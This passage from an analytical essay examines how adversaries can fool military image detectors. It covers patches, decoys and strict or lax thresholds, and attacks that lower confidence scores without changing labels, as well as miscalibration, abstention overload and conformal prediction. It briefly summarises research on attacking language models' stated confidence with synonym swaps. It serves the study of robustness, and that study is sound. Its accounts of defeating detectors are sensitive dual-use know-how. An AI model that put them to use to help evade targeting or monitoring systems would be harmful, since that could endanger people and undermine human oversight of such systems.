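| Fall in correct readings, digital | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Fall in confidence, digital | 23.4% | 3.8% |

The system output the intended wrong number in 13.8 percent of the printed tests and 15.9 percent of the digital ones. Its average confidence was still 0.962 with the impersonating border pasted into the photographs, so a supervisor watching the confidence score would have had no reason for suspicion.

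The confidence here is the detector's score for whether a plate is present, and one was. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not report how confident the second network was in the characters it read. The 3.2 percent therefore shows that the finding step stayed confident and correct while the reading step went wrong, but not that the system was confident in a wrong number. The same could happen in a military system in which one network finds vehicles and another names their type. If the operator's screen showed only the first network's score, a wrong type could appear next to a score of 0.96.

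It makes sense for an impersonator to leave that score high, because the second network can only read a plate that the detector has found. But Kalidasu and Ganapathy gave both borders the same goal at the detection step, which included lowering the confidence, so this doesn't fully explain the result. They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that a border has limited room, and a pattern that steers the second network towards one number leaves less of it for weakening the detector.

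Both borders lost some of their effect when printed, as the patterns on cars did, and the effect also depended heavily on lighting. In full sunlight the disrupting border cut correct readings by 60 percent. At night, with a camera flash, it raised them by 35 percent, and the detector was more confident than it had been without a border. The plate reflected the flash and the paper border did not. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border helped the detector locate the plate, since they had designed it to draw the detector's box outwards. A deceiver who tests a pattern only in daylight might therefore make a vehicle easier to find after dark.

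The detector's size affected the results less than the lighting did. The disrupting border, computed against a small detector, cut that detector's confidence by 20.5 percent and a larger version's by 14.2 percent. The paper does not claim that the borders would work on another plate, another car or another company's reader.

### Strict thresholds and hidden objects

Raising the detection threshold makes it easier for a pattern to hide an object, because the score doesn't have to fall as far before the detector stops reporting the object. A cautious commander might raise the threshold in response to deception, so that the detector reports only objects with high scores.

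Du and colleagues report eleven measurements of how much patches lower the score, each an average for one car under one set of conditions. The table assumes that every car normally scores 0.9. It gives the share of that score a car must keep to stay on the screen, and how many of the eleven averages would fall below the threshold.

| Detection threshold | Share of normal score needed | Measurements below the threshold |
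|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 6 of 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 9 of 11 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 11 of 11 |

At a threshold of 0.7, even the strips that cut the white car's score by only a quarter would usually have hidden it. Scores vary from frame to frame, so a car whose average score is below the threshold may still be detected in some frames. Three of the cars that Du and colleagues picture scored above 0.9 without a pattern and 0.288, 0.315 and 0.396 with one. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all three, and one with a threshold of 0.3 would detect two of them.

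Attack success rates depend on the threshold in the same way. Fang and colleagues report that their projected camouflage succeeded in all 15 physical tests. They used thresholds of 0.948 for the aerial images and 0.806 for the everyday ones, which best balanced misses and false alarms on ordinary images. According to the team's upper limits, some camouflaged vehicles scored as high as about 0.55 in the aerial set and about 0.71 in the everyday set. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 might have reported those vehicles, though with lower scores than usual. The 100 percent success rate applies to the team's thresholds and doesn't carry over to a system with a lower one.

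Lowering the threshold helps only against patterns that have partly failed. A weaker pattern might leave a jet with a score of 0.3 or 0.4, and a detector with a lower threshold would report it. To report all the jets in the example by Adhikari and colleagues, a detector would need a threshold of about 0.01, at which it would probably also report a lot of empty tarmac as jets.

A strict threshold helps against false objects and false labels because the deceiver has to reach a higher score. How much it helps depends on how far the fake's score is from the threshold. The sticker that Brown and colleagues put next to a banana produced a score of 0.99 for the label "toaster", which would have passed a threshold of 0.95. A commander who expects the enemy to hide vehicles therefore has reason to lower the threshold, while one who expects decoys has reason to raise it. Neither can tell from the detector's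 scores which tactic the enemy is using, because hidden vehicles have no scores and successful fakes have high ones.

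## Does calibration on ordinary data say anything about a deceiver?

A commander who can't tell from the scores whether the enemy is hiding tanks or using decoys may consult the detector's test report. If outputs with a score of 0.9 were right 90 percent of the time in testing, it seems reasonable to trust a score of 0.9 in the field about as much.

But the 90 percent depends on the mix of tanks, trucks, sheds and empty fields in the test images as well as on the detector, and in the field the enemy controls part of that mix. The test result holds in the field only if the share of correct outputs at each confidence score stays the same, and a deceiver gains by changing that share.

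### Adding decoys to a calibrated detector

Suppose testers run a detector on 10,000 benign images, which nobody has altered or staged to mislead it. The detector labels 1,000 of them "tank" with a score of 0.9, and 900 of those labels are right, so it is calibrated at that score. The enemy then sets out decoys that also score 0.9, as any decoy would if its image matched a tank image with that score.

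| Decoys added | Share of all images | Share of outputs scored 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 125 | 1.2% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 500 | 4.8% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 16.7% | 67% | 0.30 |

Nobody has touched the detector. It gives every real tank the same score as before, and it still mistakes the same rocks for tanks.

With 500 decoys, fewer than 5 percent of the images are deceptive, but a third of the outputs at 0.9 are. Most ordinary images show no tank and score far below 0.9, while the enemy built every decoy to reach that score. Accuracy at 0.9 can therefore be as low as 0.60 even when only about one image in twenty shows a decoy.

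The change would barely affect an average over all scores. If the other 9,000 outputs are perfectly calibrated, the 500 decoys raise the ECE from 0 to 0.043 (the 0.30 gap times the 1,500 affected outputs, divided by 10,500). That is at the low end of what Guo and colleagues found typical for uncorrected networks, so a tester would have no reason to suspect anything.

The enemy can also produce 500 outputs with fewer than 500 objects. A drone that flies the same route every day photographs the same dummies each time, so 20 dummies left in the open for 25 flights are enough. Real tanks move and hide, so they may appear in fewer pictures.

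### How far accuracy can move

The example is one case of a general bound. Take all the outputs with a score of *c*, and let *e* be the share of them that come from deceptive scenes. The other outputs are right at the rate *c*, because the detector is calibrated on benign images. Let *a* be the share of deceptive outputs that are right. Then

accuracy = (1 − *e*)*c* + *ea*.

Nobody knows *a* in advance, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

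(1 − *e*)*c* ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 − *e*)*c* + *e*.

With *c* at 0.9 and *e* at one third, accuracy lies between 0.60 and 0.93. If the 500 deceptive scenes all show decoys, every "tank" label on them is wrong and accuracy is 0.60. If they all show real tanks under nets that failed to lower the score, those labels are all right and accuracy is 0.93.

The range is always *e* wide, whatever the value of *c*. With better calibration on benign images, the commander knows more precisely where the range lies, but the range is no narrower. When every output at a given score comes from a deceptive scene, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the commander learns nothing from the test report about accuracy at that score.

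Benign calibration is therefore informative only to someone who can put a limit on *e*. A commander who wants at least 80 percent of the outputs at 0.9 to be right needs *e* to be at most 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which allows 125 decoys for every 1,000 benign outputs. The limit has to come from outside the detector, for instance from estimates of how many decoys the enemy can buy and transport, or from close inspection of a sample of the detections. If analysts inspect 100 random outputs scored 0.9 and find 30 decoys, *e* is probably between 0.21 and 0.39, assuming they missed none.

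Such an estimate goes out of date when the enemy changes the number of decoys, which is easy if inflatables cost a few hundred dollars each. It is also an average over many places, so it may be wrong for the particular target a drone crew is attacking. If ten percent of apparent targets along a whole front are decoys, there could be none in most sectors and nothing but decoys on one disused airfield.

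The bound also assumes that the undeceptive outputs are still like those in the test, which is no longer true when an enemy hides tanks. Suppose nets push 600 of the 900 real tanks below the detection threshold. The remaining outputs at 0.9 are 300 tanks and the 100 rocks and sheds that the detector always mistook for tanks, so accuracy falls to 0.75, although *e* is zero and no output comes from a deceptive scene. If the enemy also sets out 500 decoys that score 0.9, only 300 of 900 outputs are right. Armies usually use both tactics, which together lower accuracy more than either does alone.

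The usual correction for a change in base rates, which here means multiplying the score by 1 − *e*, requires knowing *e*, which the enemy controls. Fog also changes the mix of images, but engineers can collect pictures of it and recalibrate, because fog next November will resemble fog last November. A deceiver can respond to the recalibration, whereas fog doesn't get thicker when a detector works well in thin fog.

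### What the test report is still good for

Calibration on benign images describes cases without deception. In the example, the 1,000 benign outputs are right 90 percent of the time, however many decoys are added. But the operator sees 1,500 outputs with the same score and doesn't know which 1,000 the 90 percent applies to. An operator who did know could discard the other 500 without needing a score.

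A calibrated confidence score is more useful where deception is unlikely, such as when a detector counts the army's own trucks at a depot. It also supplies one of the two numbers needed to correct an estimate for decoys. A commander who believes that a fifth of the outputs at 0.9 are decoys can expect 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, to be right. With an uncalibrated detector, the commander would have to guess the 0.9 as well as the 0.8.

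Against decoys, a calibrated score is also an upper limit on accuracy. If every deceptive output is wrong, accuracy at a score of 0.6 can fall below 60 percent but can't exceed it, so a commander who wouldn't strike at a true 60 percent has no reason to strike at that score. Camouflage can push accuracy above the score. The soldier in the TNO test was present in every picture, so low scores for him understated how often the detector was right. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret when the enemy uses nets and decoys together, because real targets under nets get low scores too.

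### Do better-calibrated models fare better?

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary images may still tend to behave better on strange ones than a poorly calibrated one. If so, the test report would at least help an army choose between two detectors.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this for accidental changes to images. They ran networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on test images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared uncorrected networks with several methods meant to make scores more reliable, including temperature scaling and ensembles, which average the scores of several networks trained from different random starting points.

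With mild distortion, all the methods had similarly low ECEs. As the distortion grew, calibration got worse for every method, and the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to changed data. Temperature scaling still did better than no correction on the distorted photographs, but it gave worse probabilities than no correction on online advertising data with some of the inputs scrambled.

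Ensembles held up best on most of the data, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On handwritten digits, however, the method that did best under distortion had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, so anyone choosing a method by its ordinary test results would have rejected it.

The networks in that study are now old, but Hekler and colleagues' results on newer ones support the same conclusion. In their tests, temperature scaling worsened one network's calibration on heavily corrupted images.

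Blur is also a milder test than deliberate deception. Ensembles probably do well on blurred pictures because their members make different mistakes, which lowers their average confidence. Ten networks trained on the same photographs of tanks would probably all be confident that a good decoy with a turret and tracks was a tank, so their average confidence would stay high.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying deliberate deception in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each unaltered test image in three collections, they computed the smallest pixel change that would make the network change its label. They sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups and measured accuracy, average score and ECE in each.

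Scores were higher than accuracy in all ten groups. The gap was generally largest for images whose classification a tiny change could flip, and the ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to flip. Scores on easily flipped images also varied more between repeated training runs. ImageNet was a partial exception, because scores on its most easily flipped images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues thought this might be due to more training data and less overfitting.

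This link between calibration and vulnerability is real, but it compares images within one network. It doesn't show that a better-calibrated network is harder to fool than a worse-calibrated one. Qin and colleagues identified which training images were easy to attack and made the network less confident about them, which improved calibration, even on distorted images. A buyer with a test report wants to do the reverse and infer vulnerability from calibration.

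Temperature scaling can improve calibration on ordinary data without correcting any of the labels a deceiver has changed. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of Guo and colleagues' networks to less than a tenth of its original value, but it never changes which label scores highest, so an altered image that made the network say "truck" instead of "tank" would still do so. The correction does lower the scores on those errors, but a deceiver can offset a temperature of 2 by doubling the gap between the logits.

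Poor calibration may still be a warning sign. Galloway and colleagues argued in 2018 that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable to attack, and attributed this to networks that are too large for the variety in their training data. Their evidence comes from small image collections, and some of it is a reason not to rely on any ordinary test result. Among simple classifiers that told handwritten threes from sevens, the one with the highest accuracy on the clean test was also the easiest to attack.

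They also examined published networks trained to withstand small pixel changes. They report that when the same value was added to every pixel, which mostly changes the brightness of the background, these networks did worse than an undefended or well-regularised one. The training had prepared them for small pixel changes but not for this shift. The same caution applies to mathematical limits on how far small pixel changes can spoil calibration, because those limits don't cover a decoy such as a rubber tank.

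Poor calibration on ordinary data is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but good calibration doesn't make further checks unnecessary. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made well-performing image classifiers badly miscalibrated without changing any of the labels they assigned.

Language models give some evidence from outside image recognition. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) asked models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to answer questions and state their confidence as a percentage. They first used a public set of sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, not to change the models' confidence. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by 5 percent at most, which is the same pattern that decoys produce in the example above.

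They then altered the questions to lower the stated confidence, and compared several ways of asking the model for that confidence. One prompt had the model rate each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure. On the unaltered questions in one set, this prompt lowered Llama 3's average confidence from 87 to 61 percent. Swapping in synonyms reduced the confidence on 43 percent of the questions with this prompt, compared with 7 percent when the model gave only an answer and a confidence figure.

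A less confident method was therefore easier to disturb, and Obadinma and Zhu found the same tendency across their tests. But low average confidence isn't the same as good calibration. They also tested only attacks that lower confidence, which have more room to work when a model's answers are less extreme. The study doesn't support the hope that a cautious model is safe, and it provides little evidence about well-calibrated models. It recommends testing robustness regardless of a model's calibration.

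### A forecaster who learns from every outcome

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any opponent, even one who picks the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad. This seems to contradict the argument so far, and it raises the question of why a military classifier can't do the same.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes sequential calibration as a game with many rounds. In each round the forecaster gives a probability, for example 0.7 that the next object is a real tank. At the same time, the opponent decides whether it is one, without seeing the forecast. Each then sees the other's choice. Both remember all earlier rounds and may choose at random.

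The total error is the sum of the errors for each forecast value. If the forecaster said 0.7 in 100 rounds, 70 of the objects should have been real tanks, so if 60 were, the error for that value is 10. Under the standard definition, which *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) sets out, the forecaster is calibrated if the total error, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero as the game continues, whatever the opponent does.

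The forecaster needs to randomize to stay calibrated. If it follows a fixed rule that the opponent can work out, the opponent can present a decoy whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more and a real tank whenever it is less. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and the errors for any given forecast value all go in the same direction, so they never cancel out. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes more generally that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated in the standard game.

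The opponent's tactic in that argument would make sense on a battlefield. An army with a copy of the enemy's detector could improve its dummies until they scored above the threshold and repaint its real tanks until they scored below it.

The proof that a randomising forecaster can succeed has two steps, and Dai and Fishelson credit it to Sergiu Hart. In the first step, the forecaster is assumed to know how likely the opponent is to present a real tank in the next round, so it can repeat that probability, rounded to one of *L* fixed values. Over *T* rounds, rounding adds an error of at most about *T* ÷ *L*, and chance variation in the outcomes adds at most about √(*LT*). More values reduce the rounding error but leave fewer rounds at each value for chance variation to average out. The two errors are equal when *L* is the cube root of *T*, and each is then *T*^(2/3).

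In the second step, the forecaster no longer knows the opponent's plan. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in a game of this kind, a player who may choose at random can do just as well without that knowledge. So some random way of forecasting keeps the error as low as before against every opponent.

For 1,000 rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 100, an average error of about 0.10 per round. For a million rounds it is 10,000, an average of about 0.01. Constant factors could change these figures somewhat. Nobody improved on the exponent of two thirds for more than twenty years, until Dai and Fishelson lowered it to about 0.6629. At a million rounds this reduces the error by about 5 percent, again ignoring constants, so the improvement is mainly of mathematical interest and would make little difference to a drone unit.

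Calibration of this kind also requires little knowledge. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) points out that Foster and Vohra's result holds even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the process that generates the outcomes. Such a forecaster can be calibrated without looking at a picture or identifying a single decoy. An army could use its forecasts to decide whether striking such targets is worthwhile on average, but not to choose which ones to strike.

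### Does a fixed classifier meet the conditions?

A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed temperature doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it neither learns from outcomes nor randomises its scores. It gives the same image the same score every time, so a deceiver with a copy can predict its score for a planned scene. A deceiver without a copy has to guess, which makes the tactic less reliable but doesn't make the classifier calibrated.

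Engineers could leave the network unchanged and add a small program that learns to convert its raw scores into probabilities, based on how often earlier detections with the same score turned out to be real. If decoys reduced the share of real objects among detections scored 0.9 to 60%, the program would begin to output 0.60 for that score. This would depend on finding out, after each forecast, whether the object was real.

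In war, that information usually comes from strike assessments, in which analysts examine footage or later images to judge what a weapon hit. These can take days, and some never arrive. Delay alone makes the method very slow but doesn't defeat it. Suppose each assessment arrives 100 detections late. Engineers could run 100 separate forecasters in rotation, each handling every hundredth detection, so that each would have all its own past results before its next turn. But in 1,000 detections each forecaster would get only ten turns. By the *T*^(2/3) rule, the average error would be about 0.46 instead of 0.10. Getting back to 0.10 would take 100,000 detections, and the enemy could buy a different kind of dummy long before then.

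Missing assessments do more harm, especially when real targets are easier to confirm than false ones. A tank full of ammunition may burn for an hour, while a punctured dummy leaves little to see. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,500 outputs at 0.9 were right and 600 were wrong. If analysts confirm 60 percent of the real tanks and recognise 20 percent of the mistakes, they end up with 540 confirmed tanks and 120 confirmed errors. The learning program would then report 0.82 when the true figure is 0.60. These confirmation rates are invented, but any difference between them biases the result.

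If analysts make no assumption about the 840 unassessed strikes, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0.36, if all of them hit false targets, to 0.92, if all of them hit tanks. This is the same bound as before, with unassessed outputs in place of deceptive ones. Analysts could estimate the true rate by assessing a random sample, but an army usually looks first at the strikes that matter most or that a drone happens to be near.

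Some targets would also mislead the people who assess them. A program that took its results from reports that a real F-16 was hit at Kanatove would have recorded a success. Footage of the strike on the An-26 at Mykolaiv would have confirmed the label "An-26", although older satellite images suggested that the aircraft no longer flew.

Assessments exist only for objects that someone decided to attack or inspect. The learning program gets no results for detections that scored too low to act on, so the enemy can change which objects get those scores without the program being corrected.

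## Can the confidence score itself be attacked, and can the damage be bounded?

An enemy can keep its tanks' confidence scores below the threshold at which an army acts, even if the classifier still labels every tank correctly. If the score falls from 0.94 to 0.55 but the label stays "tank", a test that counts correct labels gives the same result as before. A system that acts only on scores above 0.8 would accept the first output and reject the second.

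### Moving the score but not the label

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) described what they believed to be the first attack aimed only at a model's uncertainty estimates, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE makes small adversarial changes to an image's pixel values. If the classifier's label is right, the changes lower that label's score, and if the label is wrong, they raise it. The program then runs the classifier again, and if the label has changed, it halves the size of the changes and retries, up to 15 times. If that fails, it leaves the image unaltered. Accuracy can't change, because the program discards any changes that alter the label.

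The attack does harm by changing the order of the scores. Anyone who acts only on a classifier's most confident outputs assumes that wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. In one of the paper's examples, a network called EfficientNet labelled both a tank and a pair of binoculars "tank", with a high score for the tank and a low one for the binoculars. After the attack, the binoculars scored higher than the tank.

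EfficientNet labelled 77.67 percent of 50,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, with or without the attack. When the attacker had white-box access and shifted pixel values by at most 0.005 of the brightness range, slightly more than one step in an 8-bit image, almost all of the 20 percent of outputs with the highest confidence scores were wrong. The network mislabelled only about 22 percent of the photographs, so the attack had given most of its errors the highest scores.

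Galil and El-Yaniv also ran the attack without access to the model's internals. They computed the shifts on ten other ResNet50 networks. From the target, they used only its predicted label. They measured the damage as the error rate among outputs above a confidence threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. With a shift of up to 0.005, this average rose from 7.0 to 43.7 percent for a ResNet50 target, but only from 6.9 to 18.5 percent for EfficientNet. With a tenth of that shift, it rose to 14.2 percent for ResNet50 and 7.9 percent for EfficientNet. The smaller shift is about an eighth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round most of it away.

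The attack also worked on systems designed to signal uncertainty. SelectiveNet has a separate output that determines whether it answers or declines. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified 0.67 percent of the images it accepted, and a white-box attack with the 0.005 limit raised that to 8.29 percent. An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks resisted the attack better than a single network, but its average error rate still rose from 6.4 to 27.9 percent when the attackers computed their shifts on networks of the same design.

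The attacker must know whether each label is right, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness. But an army knows which of its own tanks are real, and it wants low scores for them and high scores for its dummies. Camouflage nets and dummies can already make the dummies score higher than the real tanks without any computation.

### Four ways to spoil a calibrated score

Obadinma and colleagues divided attacks on confidence into four kinds. An underconfidence attack lowers every score as far as it can without changing the label, and an overconfidence attack raises every score. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the scores of correct outputs and raises those of wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. A random confidence attack gives each image a random target score, so the scores look plausible but carry little information.

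Their black-box version changes randomly placed squares in the picture by up to 0.05 of the brightness range, about 13 steps in an 8-bit image. It keeps a change only if the score moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same. It requires access to the model's scores but not its weights, and makes at most 1,000 tries. The team attacked ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a newer design, using 500 test images from each of three collections. The table gives the ECE for two of them, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs.

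| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.396 | 0.572 | 0.459 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.519 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.399 | 0.549 | 0.454 |

On the traffic signs, ResNet-50 was right 97.2 percent of the time throughout. The underconfidence attack cut its average score from 0.980 to 0.591.

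Raising the scores did little harm, because these classifiers were accurate and their scores were already high. It improved the ViT's calibration, since the ViT had been underconfident. Obadinma and colleagues expect it to do more harm to less accurate models. A recogniser that is right 25 percent of the time, as the Air Force's was on its second sensor, would have an ECE of 0.75 if an attacker raised all its scores to 1.

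There is a limit to how bad the ECE can get. In the worst case, every wrong output scores 1 and every right output has the lowest score that a top label can have, which is 1/*K* with *K* labels. If the classifier is right on a share *q* of the images,

largest ECE = *q*(1 − 1/*K*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*/*K*.

For ResNet-50 on the 43 kinds of traffic sign, the limit on ECE is 0.977, far above the 0.419 the attack reached. With only two labels, such as "military" and "civilian", the top label's score can't fall below 0.5, so a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time can't have an ECE above 0.55. Having only two labels gives little protection in practice, because any threshold well above 0.5 would still reject the outputs whose scores the attack had lowered.

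Lowering a score also took fewer queries than raising it. For traffic signs that ResNet-50 scored at about 0.90, the attack needed an average of 12 queries to lower the score by 0.10 and 99 to raise it by the same amount. Softmax explains part of the difference. With two labels, an attacker who starts at 0.90 must reduce the logit gap by 0.8 to reach 0.80, but increase it by 2.4 to reach 0.99.

These results come from attackers who could query the target. The team also tested underconfidence attacks computed on the ViT against a ResNet. One method lowered the ResNet's average score from 0.916 to 0.78 and raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.10, while another lowered the score to 0.73 and raised the ECE to 0.20. Against an ensemble of the two networks, the second method cut the average score from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised the ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048. Since the ECE is never smaller than the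 gap between average score and accuracy, the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen from at least 0.89 to at most 0.69. The attack changed the ensemble's labels even though it did not change the ViT's, and an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed that.

### How the defences did

Obadinma and colleagues tested twelve defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows how four of them affected ResNet-50's ECE.

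| Defence | CIFAR-100, before attack | CIFAR-100, after | Signs, before attack | Signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Altered logits (AAA) | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.019 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling gave good results on ordinary images but practically no protection against attacks. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) helped somewhat but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.88 to 0.79.

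AAA, a method from 2022, slightly alters the logits to mislead an attacker who queries the model and uses its scores to decide what to change next. It did well in this test because the attack depended on such queries. It would not hinder a crew that built a dummy without querying the model.

Compression scaling, which the team designed as a defence, divides the range of scores into 15 bins and moves every output into the top three or four. With three, no output scores below 0.8. This works if the classifier is usually right and an attack has pushed its scores down, as in these tests. But it also raises scores that are low for good reason, so a crude dummy that should score 0.4 would score above 0.8. Obadinma and colleagues point out that users can still set aside the lowest-ranked share of outputs, and with this defence they would have to do that instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

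### Forcing a system to decline

Many proposed safeguards rely on abstention, where the system gives no classification when its confidence score is low and passes the case to a person or another sensor. This protects against uncertainty that no one caused on purpose, but it also gives an adversary a reason to lower scores, because each low score takes up an analyst's time or leaves a target alone for a while.

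Suppose a system detects 100 real missile launchers and 900 ordinary trucks a day and labels them all correctly. It refers every detection that scores below its abstention threshold of 0.8 to one analyst, who can check 160 a day and takes them in random order. Normally 10 percent of detections fall below the threshold, so the analyst receives 100 referrals, 10 of them launchers. The enemy then lowers the scores of 300 trucks, 80 launchers, or both from above the threshold to about 0.6.

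| Scores lowered | Referrals | Launchers accepted automatically | Launchers the analyst checks | Launchers nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 300 trucks | 400 | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| 80 launchers | 180 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Both | 480 | 10 | 30 | 60 |

All 1,000 labels are still right in every row, but in the last row the army acts on at most 40 launchers instead of 100.

The analyst could check everything labelled "launcher" first. All 90 referred launchers would then fit into the day's 160 cases, however many trucks were waiting. The enemy could respond by putting out cheap dummies that the classifier labels "launcher" with a score of 0.6, which would also go to the front of the queue. A poor dummy may work better than a convincing one that scores 0.9, because the system would accept the convincing one without referring it to the analyst.

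Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would clear the queue, but the system would also accept outputs that it was right to refer to an operator. A drone that has lost its link to the operator cannot refer the case to anyone. If it declines to attack on its own, it leaves the launcher intact, so an abstention can help the enemy nearly as much as a missed detection.

Obadinma and colleagues warn that underconfidence attacks can add to reviewers' workload. They also cite user studies by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in which a few confident errors damaged people's trust in a system, and correct answers with low confidence also reduced it, though less. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, add that operators who monitor calibration may withdraw a model when the figures look abnormal, so an attacker could spoil the calibration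 just to get the model withdrawn.

### An upper bound on calibration error

Emde and colleagues first confirmed that confidence scores can be attacked. By shifting pixel values by 2/255, they raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any predicted label. An adversarially trained version started at 0.090, and their most harmful attack raised it to 0.135. Another attack, which raised the confidence scores, lowered the adversarially trained model's calibration error to 0.009, presumably because the model had been underconfident. A monitoring team that tracked only calibration error would have mistaken this attack for an improvement.

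They then asked how bad calibration can get if someone may change each image by a limited amount. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and the limit on that size is called the radius. For each image, their method requires a guarantee that no change within the radius can alter the label or move the score outside known lower and upper limits.

Gaussian smoothing, an earlier technique, provides both. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and averages the results. A small change to the image barely alters the average, and mathematicians have worked out the most it can change. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. At a thousand copies a second, that would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a drone in flight.

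Given those limits, the worst-case Brier score is easy to calculate exactly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, where a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For example, suppose a right output scores 0.9 and could range from 0.8 to 0.96, and a wrong output scores 0.6 and could range from 0.45 to 0.7. The worst case puts the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.7, which raises the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.265.

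The ECE is harder to bound because a small change can move a score into another bin, where its error no longer cancels out an opposite one. Emde and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver to search for the worst arrangement of scores, and they call the result an approximate bound. The solver found higher values than two simpler methods did, in some cases by about 0.2, but it may also stop short of the true worst case, so an army could not treat the figure as a strict guarantee.

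The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the models with the highest certified accuracy, the share of images whose label is right and provably stays the same. The last row is for models they trained further on attacks against calibration, and it uses the better of two versions.

| Radius of the permitted change | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
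| Approximate bound on ECE, adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| Approximate bound on ECE, further training | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.471 |

The bounds cover only images whose labels the method can guarantee. At a radius of 1.00, well over half of the images either lack that guarantee or have the wrong label. On ImageNet the further training made a difference of only one or two points.

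A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A radius of 0.05, spread evenly over them, changes each value by 0.0009, less than a quarter of a step in an 8-bit image. The bound of 0.10 at that radius is informative, but an ordinary image file could not store such a small change. At a radius of 0.50 the bound is above 0.4, so the scores could be wrong by 40 percentage points on average without exceeding the bound.

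### A set of labels instead of a score

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. The classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the true label at a rate the engineers choose in advance. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Engineers choose an error rate α and set aside *n* labelled images that they did not use in training. For each image, they calculate how badly the true label fits, for instance as 1 minus its score. They sort these misfit values in ascending order and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every label whose misfit is at or below the cutoff.

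With 99 images and an α of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest misfit. If that is 0.70, the set includes every label that scores at least 0.30. An image with scores of 0.55 for tank, 0.35 for truck and 0.10 for bus gets the set {tank, truck}. A system could act when the set contains one label and refer the image to an analyst when the set contains more than one.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the misfit value of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90 percent. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that nothing but chance distinguishes the new image from those the engineers set aside. The scores don't have to be calibrated, and the engineers don't have to know anything about the network.

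The 90 percent is an average over all images. If 950 out of 1,000 images show trucks and 50 show missile launchers, a system could leave "launcher" out of the set for all 50 and still be right for 95 percent of the images.

A deceiver breaks the exchangeability condition. Suppose paint lowers the tank's score in the example from 0.55 to 0.20 and raises the truck's to 0.70. The tank's misfit is now 0.80, above the cutoff, so the set is {truck}, and the system acts on a single, wrong label. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) reports that the ordinary method misses its target coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, on attacked images even when the network has had adversarial training. Experiments in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) also show coverage breaking down when engineers choose the cutoff on clean images and test on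 attacked ones. If only a share *e* of the images are deceptive, coverage can fall to 0.9 × (1 − *e*), by the same reasoning as for accuracy among decoys.

### Robust sets and their price

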